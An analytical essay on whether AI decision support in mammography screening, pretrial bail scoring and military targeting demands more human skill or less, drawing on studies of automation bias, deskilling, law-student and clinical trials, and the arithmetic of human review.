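# Human judgment in AI-assisted decisions in medicine, law and the military: does assistance demand more skill or less?

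## Decision-support systems and the skills at issue

Decision support is software that recommends, scores or flags while a person makes the formal decision. Hospitals have long used simple versions, such as programs that warn a doctor when two drugs interact. Other systems now read medical images, estimate whether a defendant will come back to court, and pick out possible military targets in drone video. In each case a trained professional makes the final decision, and people disagree about how the software changes the training they need. It might let a less skilled person do the job, make the job harder, or be good enough that the person's check adds nothing.

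Some of this disagreement is about facts, and experiments can help with it. But a fair amount comes from the word "skill", which covers several abilities, and one can improve while another declines.

### A mammogram, a bail hearing and a target

A radiologist in a breast-screening programme reads hundreds of X-ray images a week, most of which show no cancer. Transpara, a commercial AI product, assists by giving each examination a risk score from 1 to 98 and marking suspicious calcium deposits on the images with a diamond and suspicious soft tissue with a circle. The vendor sorts the scores into low, intermediate and elevated risk. It expects about 0.25, 4 and 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations in those bands, according to a study from October 2026, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. Roughly five in six examinations with an elevated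 score should therefore turn up no cancer, and the radiologist has to decide which elevated-score examinations to follow up.

A judge in the United States decides soon after an arrest whether the person goes free until trial, and on what conditions. Some courts give the judge scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system with nine inputs. These are the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed court dates and sentences. In most places staff look these up in local databases. The PSA converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, which estimate the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, a US project on pretrial policy, also describes a separate yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

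A locally written table then links scores to release conditions. In an example from Fresno County, California, scores of 1 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest correspond to release on a promise to return, while scores of 5 and 6 correspond to release under the county's pretrial services. The judge may also have the police report, the lawyers' arguments, the victim's account and information about the defendant's job, housing and health. APPR stresses that the judge always makes the final decision.

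Targeting officers in the US military use the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around a possible target, and a human analyst checks the label. In a single interface, the officer can then select the target, compare the available means of striking it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. An algorithm can also rank the options. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users had doubled since January. A Pentagon official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

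### Support, automation and the order of advice

Under full automation, no person decides the individual case. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the example of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reading the images. The mammogram, bail and targeting decisions are not fully automated, because a person signs off on each one. However, a decision can easily shift between assisted and fully automated without new software.

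Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied the use of Vara MG, a German product, between 2021 and 2023. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, and radiologists still read those, typically in about 16 seconds each. The researchers also modelled what would happen if radiologists did not read them. The software would produce the same output, but it would be automating the decision for those women instead of supporting a radiologist's.

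Targeting software can also come close to the limit of what counts as decision support. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, a 2026 article for the defence publisher Janes, describes a set-up in which a person approves a target and the software handles the rest of the link between sensor and weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. This is still decision support because a person makes the formal decision, but that person may do very little of the work.

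In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) use the term "decision substitution" for the point at which the clinician no longer has a real share in the decision. They apply it to tools so complex that no clinician could assess all the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable time. Vendors may call such a tool support while busy clinicians use it as a replacement. This test seems too strict, because being able to check the answer independently probably matters more than being able to follow the reasoning. A radiologist can't trace how a neural network arrived at a score, but can look at the circled spot and disagree.

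Systems also differ in when they give advice, and Vara MG gives it at two points. The "normal" tag is in the radiologist's worklist before the reading starts. The "safety net" shows an alert after the reading if the radiologist found nothing suspicious in an examination that the model rated highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override, and radiologists in the German study overrode about half of the alerts they saw.

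Advice that comes after a person has assessed a case leaves their own assessment intact and adds a second one. When the advice comes first, the person may start from the machine's answer and look for reasons to accept it. A judge who opens a file with the PSA scores on top faces this risk, although a court could ask for a provisional decision before showing them. Reversing the order would be much harder with Maven. The military collects more video than its analysts can watch, so the software's detections largely determine what they look at.

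### Five skills under one word

The most familiar skill is doing the task without the machine's help, such as finding a tumour, assessing a defendant or recognising a vehicle in a video. It is measured by how well a person performs unaided.

Judging an output is a different ability, and how hard it is depends a lot on the form of the output. A radiologist can easily check a circled region on a mammogram by looking at it again, but checking a fluent written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has so far helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

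The judge is worse off than either. A careful judge can notice if staff entered the wrong conviction, but has nothing to inspect in the forecast itself. Fresno County's material gives an 85% success rate for people with a new-arrest score of 2, and that figure could be accurate whether or not a particular defendant with that score is arrested again.

Another skill is knowing when to rely on the machine, which is more about kinds of cases than single ones. For example, users need to know whether a mammography score is still accurate in women who have had breast surgery, or whether a target detector works in snow. A person shows appropriate reliance by taking the machine's advice when it is right and keeping their own answer when it is wrong. Personal experience is a poor way to learn this. Hundreds of US hospitals ran a warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before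 outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Sánchez points out that clinicians met its alerts one patient at a time and could not judge its overall record. Someone has to count the results across many patients, which the person at the bedside usually can't do.

Taking over when the machine fails requires the skill to do the work unaided and a current understanding of what the machine was and wasn't handling. According to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, people can lose both and so be unprepared when control returns to them. A Pentagon official told an audience in 2026 that before Maven, the same targeting work ran across eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. An officer who arrived after Maven may never have worked that way.

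Finally, someone has to weigh what is at stake for the people affected. Janhonen and colleagues describe discharge software that clears a patient to go home for physical therapy, although the patient can't walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. The recommendation may be valid given the medical record, which doesn't mention the stairs. Other cases require a value judgment that more data wouldn't settle. A PSA score estimates risk, but it doesn't determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail who hasn't been convicted. Even if an analyst is right that the box contains a military vehicle, the officer still has to ask who is standing next to it.

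### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers, selected from 13,821 across several fields, and found that workload, task complexity and time pressure all affect how strongly people show this bias.

Researchers call the first kind of mistake an error of commission. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital patient who was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The nurse noticed that the screen on the drug-dispensing cabinet didn't match the patient's medication record, which was correct, but trusted the screen and gave 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug. Staff caught the error the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had dropped.

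An error of omission leaves less of a trace because it involves no action. For example, if the software doesn't mark a visible tumour on a mammogram, the radiologist may move on without reporting it. In a small British experiment that Sánchez reviews, readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they worked without it.

Automation complacency means watching a machine less closely than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An analyst who has confirmed two hundred correct yellow boxes in a row and now clicks through the rest without looking at the video is complacent, even if the remaining boxes are also correct and no error results. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, users of clinical software are least likely to catch its mistakes when the system has been generally reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and their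 shift is nearly over.

Automation complacency and automation bias overlap. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traced both to where people direct their attention and found that they affect experts as well as beginners. Reduced attention is not always a fault. For example, a radiologist who spends 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal" may be using their time sensibly. Whether that is complacency depends on how often the tag is wrong and how harmful a missed cancer would be.

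People can also err in the other direction by rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Good examples from practice are harder to find, partly because an override that turns out badly looks like an ordinary human mistake. The nearest one in Sánchez's review is a trial in which doctors could consult GPT-4, a 2023 language model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The researchers suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test that explanation.

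### Three questions in one

Whether assistance demands more skill or less depends on whether a person needs the skill to reach a given average result with the machine's help or to improve on the machine's results. A separate question is what skills people keep after working with the machine for years.

Suppose the software gets 90 of every 100 yes-or-no cases right. Someone who always copies it also gets 90 right, with no skill in the task. To do better, the person has to override it sometimes. Since there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or spoils a correct answer, so the person beats the software only if more than half of the overrides are corrections. Only 10% of random overrides would be corrections, so the person has to find cases in which the software is more than five times as likely as usual to be wrong.

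Suppose an update makes the software right in 98 cases out of 100. Someone who copies its answers will also get 98 right, still with no skill. But useful corrections become harder to make, because a person who wants to beat the software now has to find cases in which an error is more than 25 times as likely as usual.

The one-half threshold is right only if all errors are equally bad, which is rarely true. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up, overriding a "normal" tag is justified once the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 20. A radiologist can then be wrong in most overrides and still do more good than harm. This is one reason accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a human check is worth having, and why the skill of weighing stakes can't be separated from the skill of judging outputs.

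Neither calculation measures how much skill people retain without the software. Two radiologists who copy its answers score the same, even if one trained for years without it and the other never did. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. Both can go unnoticed as long as the machine runs, but they matter when it fails or when someone has to check it.

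Actual results diverge in a similar way. In the studies that Sánchez reviews, a Swedish screening programme found more cancers with AI support, but doctors with access to GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 working alone. Polish endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without AI after its use had become routine, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the decline.

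There are three competing views about AI assistance and human skill. The first is that assistance lowers the skill a job needs, because the software supplies expertise and a less trained person can get results that used to take a specialist. The second is that assistance raises it, because the software takes over the easy work and leaves people with the hard cases and the job of catching its mistakes. The third is that people should stop checking machines' work on tasks the machines do better, because human corrections will do more harm than good.

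Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example from aircraft carriers that partly fits the last of these views. The US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual also requires them to monitor the launch closely, and they remain responsible for the aircraft.

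## The view that assistance lowers the skill a job needs

Specialists take years to train, so hospitals, law firms and armies would have a lot to gain if this view were right. The argument for it depends on four claims:

1. Software can pick up much of what experts know, including things they do well but couldn't write down as rules.
2. People who lack the expertise can still act well on the software's advice.
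3. Weak performers therefore gain the most, which narrows the gap between them and the best.
4. Losing a skill that the machine has made unnecessary does no harm, because a patient cares about getting better and not about how the doctor managed it.

There is good evidence that assistance narrows the gap between inexperienced and experienced people in routine work. It is much less clear that inexperienced people can act well on advice about open-ended problems. The claim about lost skills holds only under strict conditions. Supporters can also point to a US Army corps that did its targeting with about twenty people, although a smaller staff isn't necessarily less skilled.

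### Customer support

The best-known evidence comes from technical support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered customers' questions by chat for a large US software company. From late 2020 the company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model several generations behind today's. The assistant followed the chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

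The developers had trained the software on past conversations labelled by outcome, with extra weight on those of the top performers, so the software drew on their expertise. Good agents, for example, ask more questions before they offer a fix. It is hard to write a rule for when to ask a question, but a model can learn the habit from examples.

Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare each agent's output before and after, and use agents who didn't yet have it to account for seasonal changes. The number of problems an agent solved per hour rose by 15% on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. It rose by 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents and didn't change significantly for the most skilled fifth. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

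This was surprising because earlier computer technology had mostly helped skilled workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite experiments in writing, programming and consulting in which generative AI also helped weaker performers most.

However, a gap can narrow because weak performers improve or because strong ones get worse, and only improvement supports the argument. Among the most skilled support agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the tool may have distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

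Occasional software outages let the researchers check what agents had learned. Agents who had used the assistant for a few months still handled chats faster during an outage than they had before they ever used it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. These estimates are rough because outages were rare. If they are right, agents learned some of the skill by using the assistant, which suggests that assistance helps people acquire the skill faster, not that the job needs less of it.

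### Law students

Legal work is closer to the decisions this report covers, and researchers at the University of Minnesota have run several experiments on it. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 60 law students four tasks in the summer of 2023. After about two hours of training videos, each student did two tasks with GPT-4 and two without AI. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had written it or whether the student had used GPT-4.

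| Task | Average grade out of 4, without and with GPT-4 | Average minutes, without and with | Effect of being one grade better on another task, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint for a federal court | 3.14, 3.31 | 161, 122 | 0.66, 0.16 |
| House-painting contract | 3.00, 3.24 | 70, 48 | 0.56, 0.19 |
| Section of an employee handbook | 3.20, 3.26 | 37, 29 | 0.01, 0.06 |
| Memo advising a client | 2.92, 2.85 | 244, 216 | 0.29, 0.25 |

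GPT-4 saved time on every task, but only the contract grades rose by a statistically significant amount. The last column shows whether GPT-4 narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students. Without GPT-4, a student who scored a full grade higher on another task typically scored 0.66 higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, that advantage shrank to 0.16, so being a strong student made little difference to the complaint grade.

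The design may exaggerate this effect. Half of the students wrote the complaint and the contract unaided, while the other half did the handbook section and the memo unaided. The 0.66 therefore comes from comparing two similar drafting tasks, but the 0.16 comes from using handbook and memo grades to predict performance on the complaint. Those grades might have been poor predictors even if nobody had used GPT-4.

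GPT-4 did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger students on the handbook section or the memo. For the memo, students had to read four court cases and advise a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product. This task most resembled a lawyer's judgment, and GPT-4 made nobody noticeably better at it. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an earlier exam experiment, similarly found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class improved a lot with GPT-4, while those at the top did worse.

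Later models improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools from 2024 on 127 law students: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model designed to reason before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Both tools improved the overall quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

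Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether o1-preview or Vincent AI made the work more accurate. The students' work contained 11 hallucinations (invented cases or facts) with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI. A supervising lawyer may treat sloppy writing as a warning that the research is sloppy too, but if every memo is well written, the supervisor loses that warning and has to check the substance.

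The newest of these experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and about 100 students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account of the trial, describes four steps. Students first had up to 75 minutes to summarize a rule from five legal sources, and one group used Gemini. Everyone then took a short closed-book test and wrote a memo applying the rule to a client's problem, both without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

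According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the Gemini group's summaries were 50% to 70% better, and the same students later wrote better memos without AI. The law school takes this as a sign that early use of AI had strengthened their independent reasoning. But students could consult their own summaries while writing the memo, so the Gemini group had better notes. The closed-book test is a better check of what they had learned, and on that test the researchers found only that AI hadn't reduced comprehension.

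In the revision step, Gemini often improved weak memos and sometimes made strong ones worse. The students' ranking stayed much the same, but their work became more alike. A firm that wants every memo to be decent might accept this, but it is a risk for a client with a difficult case, who wants the best memo.

### Clinical officers in Nairobi

In medicine, the argument has its strongest moral appeal where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care. Their patients may have no physician to see, so most aren't choosing between a physician and a clinical officer with software.

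In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomized trial in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with an assistant called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. It read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. The officer could read its advice and decide whether to follow it. The assistant cost about four US cents per patient.

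The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

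The officers' records did improve. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. But officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may come from text it wrote, and better notes help patients only if their care changes too.

The trial also shows that good advice from software can fail to reach the patient, because the officers still needed the skill to recognise it and act on it. The physicians examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had shown a red signal and rated its advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of the cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in just 28% of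 the cases.

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues suggests that a cheap assistant can improve the records of people with modest training without much improving their patients' short-term results. This evidence doesn't settle whether less trained clinicians can replace more trained ones. The trial compared clinical officers with other clinical officers, not with physicians, and its subgroup analysis didn't separate weaker officers from stronger ones.

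### When weaker performers lose

The clearest case of weaker performers losing out also comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 small-business owners for five months and randomly chose which of them would get a business adviser powered by GPT-4.

On average the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they carried out.

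The gain for strong performers is uncertain, and running a shop differs from practising medicine. Still, the result directly challenges the idea that people without expertise can act well on a machine's advice. A support agent gets a suggested reply to one question and sees the customer's reaction within minutes, whereas a shopkeeper might get ten reasonable ideas, have money for one, and wait months to find out whether it worked. A doctor choosing a treatment or a lawyer choosing a strategy is often closer to the shopkeeper.

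*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of AI in education, makes a similar argument. According to the study, who benefits from generative AI depends on "AI interaction competence", the ability to state a goal, interpret the answers and refine them. Training and guidance narrowed the differences in how much people benefited without lowering average performance.

My best reading of the two sets of results would be that levelling depends on the advice being easy to use.

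Weak performers catch up when they can copy a reply and quickly see whether it worked. But choosing among plausible suggestions takes skill, and people who lack it can end up worse off.

### What an average leaves out

Even where levelling is real, the job may not need less skill in the cases the machine gets wrong. Suppose that, working alone, a novice gets 70 of every 100 cases right and a specialist gets 85. Both then receive software that gets 90 right. The novice accepts every answer and scores 90. The specialist overrides the software six times, correcting four errors and spoiling two good answers, and scores 92.

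The gap has shrunk from 15 cases to 2, and a study of average performance would report strong levelling. But in the ten cases where the software was wrong, the specialist got four right and the novice got none. An employer can reasonably hire the novice if the software's errors in those four cases are clumsy sentences in a contract, but if they are missed cancers, the two-case gap may be a poor measure of what the specialist contributes.

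Results like those from customer support and the law schools are mostly averages over all the work people did, so they are good evidence about typical work done with AI. To find out whether a less trained person can do the job, researchers would also have to compare novices and specialists on the cases where the AI erred, and weight each mistake by the harm it does.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

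Supporters reply that the machine's failures will become rarer until the old skill isn't worth keeping. The surgeon Nabil Chehade, an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, gave an example at a conference that Tanner (2026) reported on in November in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* Chehade had once worried that young surgeons who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, and never learned to open the abdomen, might not know how to fix something that went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need that skill, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

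This is one surgeon's recollection, not a study, but the reasoning is sound, if limited. Nobody thinks less of a doctor who can't do something that patients no longer need. The example also shows one skill replacing another more than it shows a job becoming easier, since keyhole and robotic surgery require their own training.

The argument holds only if the machine is available whenever someone needs it. A hospital can buy spare equipment, but a military unit's enemy may try to cut its connection. Eric Poon of Duke Health told the same conference that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI isn't there. The Polish endoscopists who found fewer growths without AI may be an example of such discomfort harming performance, if AI did cause the decline.

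For the job to need less skill, the machine also has to handle the hard cases, and handling "many" complications leaves some to the surgeon. Suppose one keyhole operation in 200 still requires the surgeon to open the abdomen. A surgeon who does 200 operations a year would need the skills of open surgery about once a year, which is too seldom to stay in practice. A skill that is rarely needed can therefore become harder to keep, even though it is just as valuable when it is needed.

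A hospital could keep a few people who are good at the old technique, so that most surgeons wouldn't have to learn it. This is probably the most defensible version of the view, because it lowers the skill that most people need without giving it up altogether. It works if there is time to hand the case over. A junior lawyer can leave a difficult memo for a partner until the morning, but a surgeon with a bleeding patient may have only minutes. The junior also has to notice that the memo is difficult, which takes some of the expertise that the software was supposed to replace.

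Some skills may remain necessary even if no individual user seems to need them. The customer-support assistant learned from the best agents' conversations, and those agents followed its suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant got worse during their study, but they warn that later versions may be less able to handle new problems if the best agents contribute fewer solutions of their own.

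## The view that assistance raises the skill a job needs

On this view, people need more skill as the software assisting them improves. When software handles the routine cases, the person is left mostly with hard cases and the software's own mistakes. The person also gets less of the everyday practice that used to prepare people for hard cases.

The argument is decades older than today's AI. It is most convincing when applied to people who have to step in when a system fails. For people who review every recommendation, its strength depends a lot on how many errors they fix and how many they introduce.

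### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes the classic case that assistance raises the skill a job needs. It is mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. It starts with an engineer who automates a plant because human operators seem slow and unreliable. The engineer can automate only some of the tasks, so the operators keep the rest, which may be an odd assortment. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

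Taking over manual control is hard for an operator who is out of practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of their own correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal running.

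Operators' knowledge also fades, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a process manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for that.

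Watching an automated system is also hard, because even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

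Asking people to monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do raises a more basic problem. The computer may work faster and take more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to accept or reject them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. This reasoning arguably goes too far, since it could also be used to justify dropping the human check altogether.

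She concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Operators may themselves want to run the process by hand. At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched it to manual unless managers were present.

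The argument is weaker for decision support than for an automated plant. A radiologist who uses Transpara still reads every mammogram, and a judge with a PSA score still decides every case, so they keep practising, although with the software's opinion in front of them. Bainbridge also accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time, and a lawyer with a week to write a brief has far more time than a plant operator in an emergency. The argument applies better where software does the searching. Maven's analysts mostly look where the detector has drawn a box, so they may get little practice at finding what it missed.

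Recent writers have extended the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) claims that "Oversight degrades the overseer." *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) more cautiously separates knowing what to want from being able to check an output, and argues that only the second clearly erodes without practice. On this view, an officer who no longer identifies vehicles might get worse at spotting a wrong label, but could still judge whether a strike is worth the danger to bystanders. Kahn hopes that AI will give military staff more time for such choices, including whether an attack complies with the laws of war, although moral judgment may also fade if people stop exercising it.

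### More automation, worse failures

Human-factors researchers have since tested part of Bainbridge's argument by varying how much of a task a system does. The least automated systems only collect or analyse information, more automated ones recommend or select an action, and the most automated carry it out. Across 18 such experiments, people generally performed better with more automation as long as it worked.

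Nine of the experiments also measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down. In five of them, people did worse after the breakdown when more of the task had been automated, and most of the others found no effect. The harm was greatest when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action, though this appears to rest on very few experiments.

If this holds, a small change in a product, such as adding a recommendation, could matter a lot. A PSA score gives a judge information about risk, but Fresno County's table links the score to a release condition. Maven makes a similar change when it goes from labelling a vehicle to ranking the ways to strike it. In both cases the person has less reason to work through the choice themselves, and is probably less ready to make it if the recommendation is unavailable.

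These were mostly laboratory tasks with students, so they show people losing track of a situation more than losing a skill over years. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. A complete breakdown is also easy to notice, whereas a doctor using decision support is more likely to face a system that is running normally and has given one wrong answer.

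Such an answer is easy to miss because people watch a reliable system less closely, particularly if it doesn't explain what it does, according to research summarized in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In one experiment, people detected more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but they still detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) linked complacency to having many tasks at once, and a common view was that only people juggling several tasks were affected. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found automation bias in people with a single task too. Those tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the answers were hard to verify. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically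 significant against a control group, so the evidence is suggestive. It suggests that giving a doctor a quiet room and one case at a time may not be enough to prevent the bias.

### The arithmetic of checking

Someone who reviews a machine's answers can correct its errors, but can also spoil answers that were right. Three numbers describe the result:

- *e* is the share of cases that the machine gets wrong.
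- *c* is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of the machine's right answers that the reviewer spoils.

The reviewer corrects *e·c* of all cases and spoils *(1−e)·f*. Review therefore improves the results only if *e·c > (1−e)·f*, or equivalently, *c/f > (1−e)/e*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the machine's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers, so *c/f* is 30. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases as the machine improves.

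| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers without and with review | *c/f* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 19 | 950, 961 | 19 |
| 1% | 6 | about 20 | 990, 976 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | about 20 | 999, 980 | 999 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. At an error rate of 5% the review adds 11 right answers, but at 1% it removes about 14. The review stops helping once the error rate falls below about 3.2%.

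Catching more errors would not be enough to fix this. If the machine gets 10 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who caught all ten errors but spoiled 2% of the right answers would do more harm than good. A reviewer who caught six of the ten could spoil at most six of the 990 right answers and still break even. In this sense, reviewing a more accurate machine takes more skill at telling right answers from wrong ones.

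Real reviewers can be much worse than the one in the table. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe drugs on a simulated system. The researchers set its simple pop-up alerts to be right in some scenarios and wrong in others. Each scenario included one drug that was dangerous for the patient. The students could consult a drug reference and were told in the instructions that the alerts were occasionally incorrect.

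When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug, the students missed it 77.8% of the time, compared with 49.1% when they had no alerts. They therefore corrected only 22.2% of these errors (*c*). When the system rightly gave no alert about a comparable safe drug, they still left it out in 5.3% of scenarios (*f*). At these rates, checking unflagged drugs would reduce mistakes only if more than about 19% of those drugs were dangerous.

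The threshold for alerts is nearly the same. The students obeyed 64.3% of false alerts and overrode 8.3% of correct ones, so checking the alerts would lead to fewer errors than obeying them all only if more than about 19% were false.

Practising doctors might do better than students. In a mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists too, but less than beginners. The calculation also treats prescribing a dangerous drug and leaving out a safe one as equally bad, though the first is usually much worse. At the table's error rate of 1%, the review would still be worthwhile if correcting an error did at least 3.3 times as much good as changing a right answer to a wrong one did harm.

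### When errors become rare

The table is also based on the unlikely assumptions that *c* and *f* stay the same as the machine improves and that the reviewer sees every case.

A sensible reviewer who learns that the machine is right 99% of the time will want stronger evidence before overriding it. Suppose this reviewer now corrects only 30% of the machine's errors but changes just 0.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer would make three corrections and introduce about two errors. A careful reviewer can therefore still do more good than harm when the machine improves. But the net gain is only about one right answer per 1,000 cases reviewed, so the reviewer could understandably lose interest.

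If they do lose interest, *c* falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on managing AI output where mistakes are costly, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so the cost of checking can rise as the AI gets more accurate. It also cites an economic model by Bastani and Cachon in which an employer must pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant as the AI improves.

The number of cases may change too. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the error rate. Each review is more accurate, but the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

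Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, also accounts for the reviewer's time. In one of his examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses someone 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong in more than about 0.85% of drafts. At any error rate above that, a worker who knows the rate and checks for the best length of time still leaves errors in about 0.85% of finished drafts. Within that range, a better AI saves the worker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

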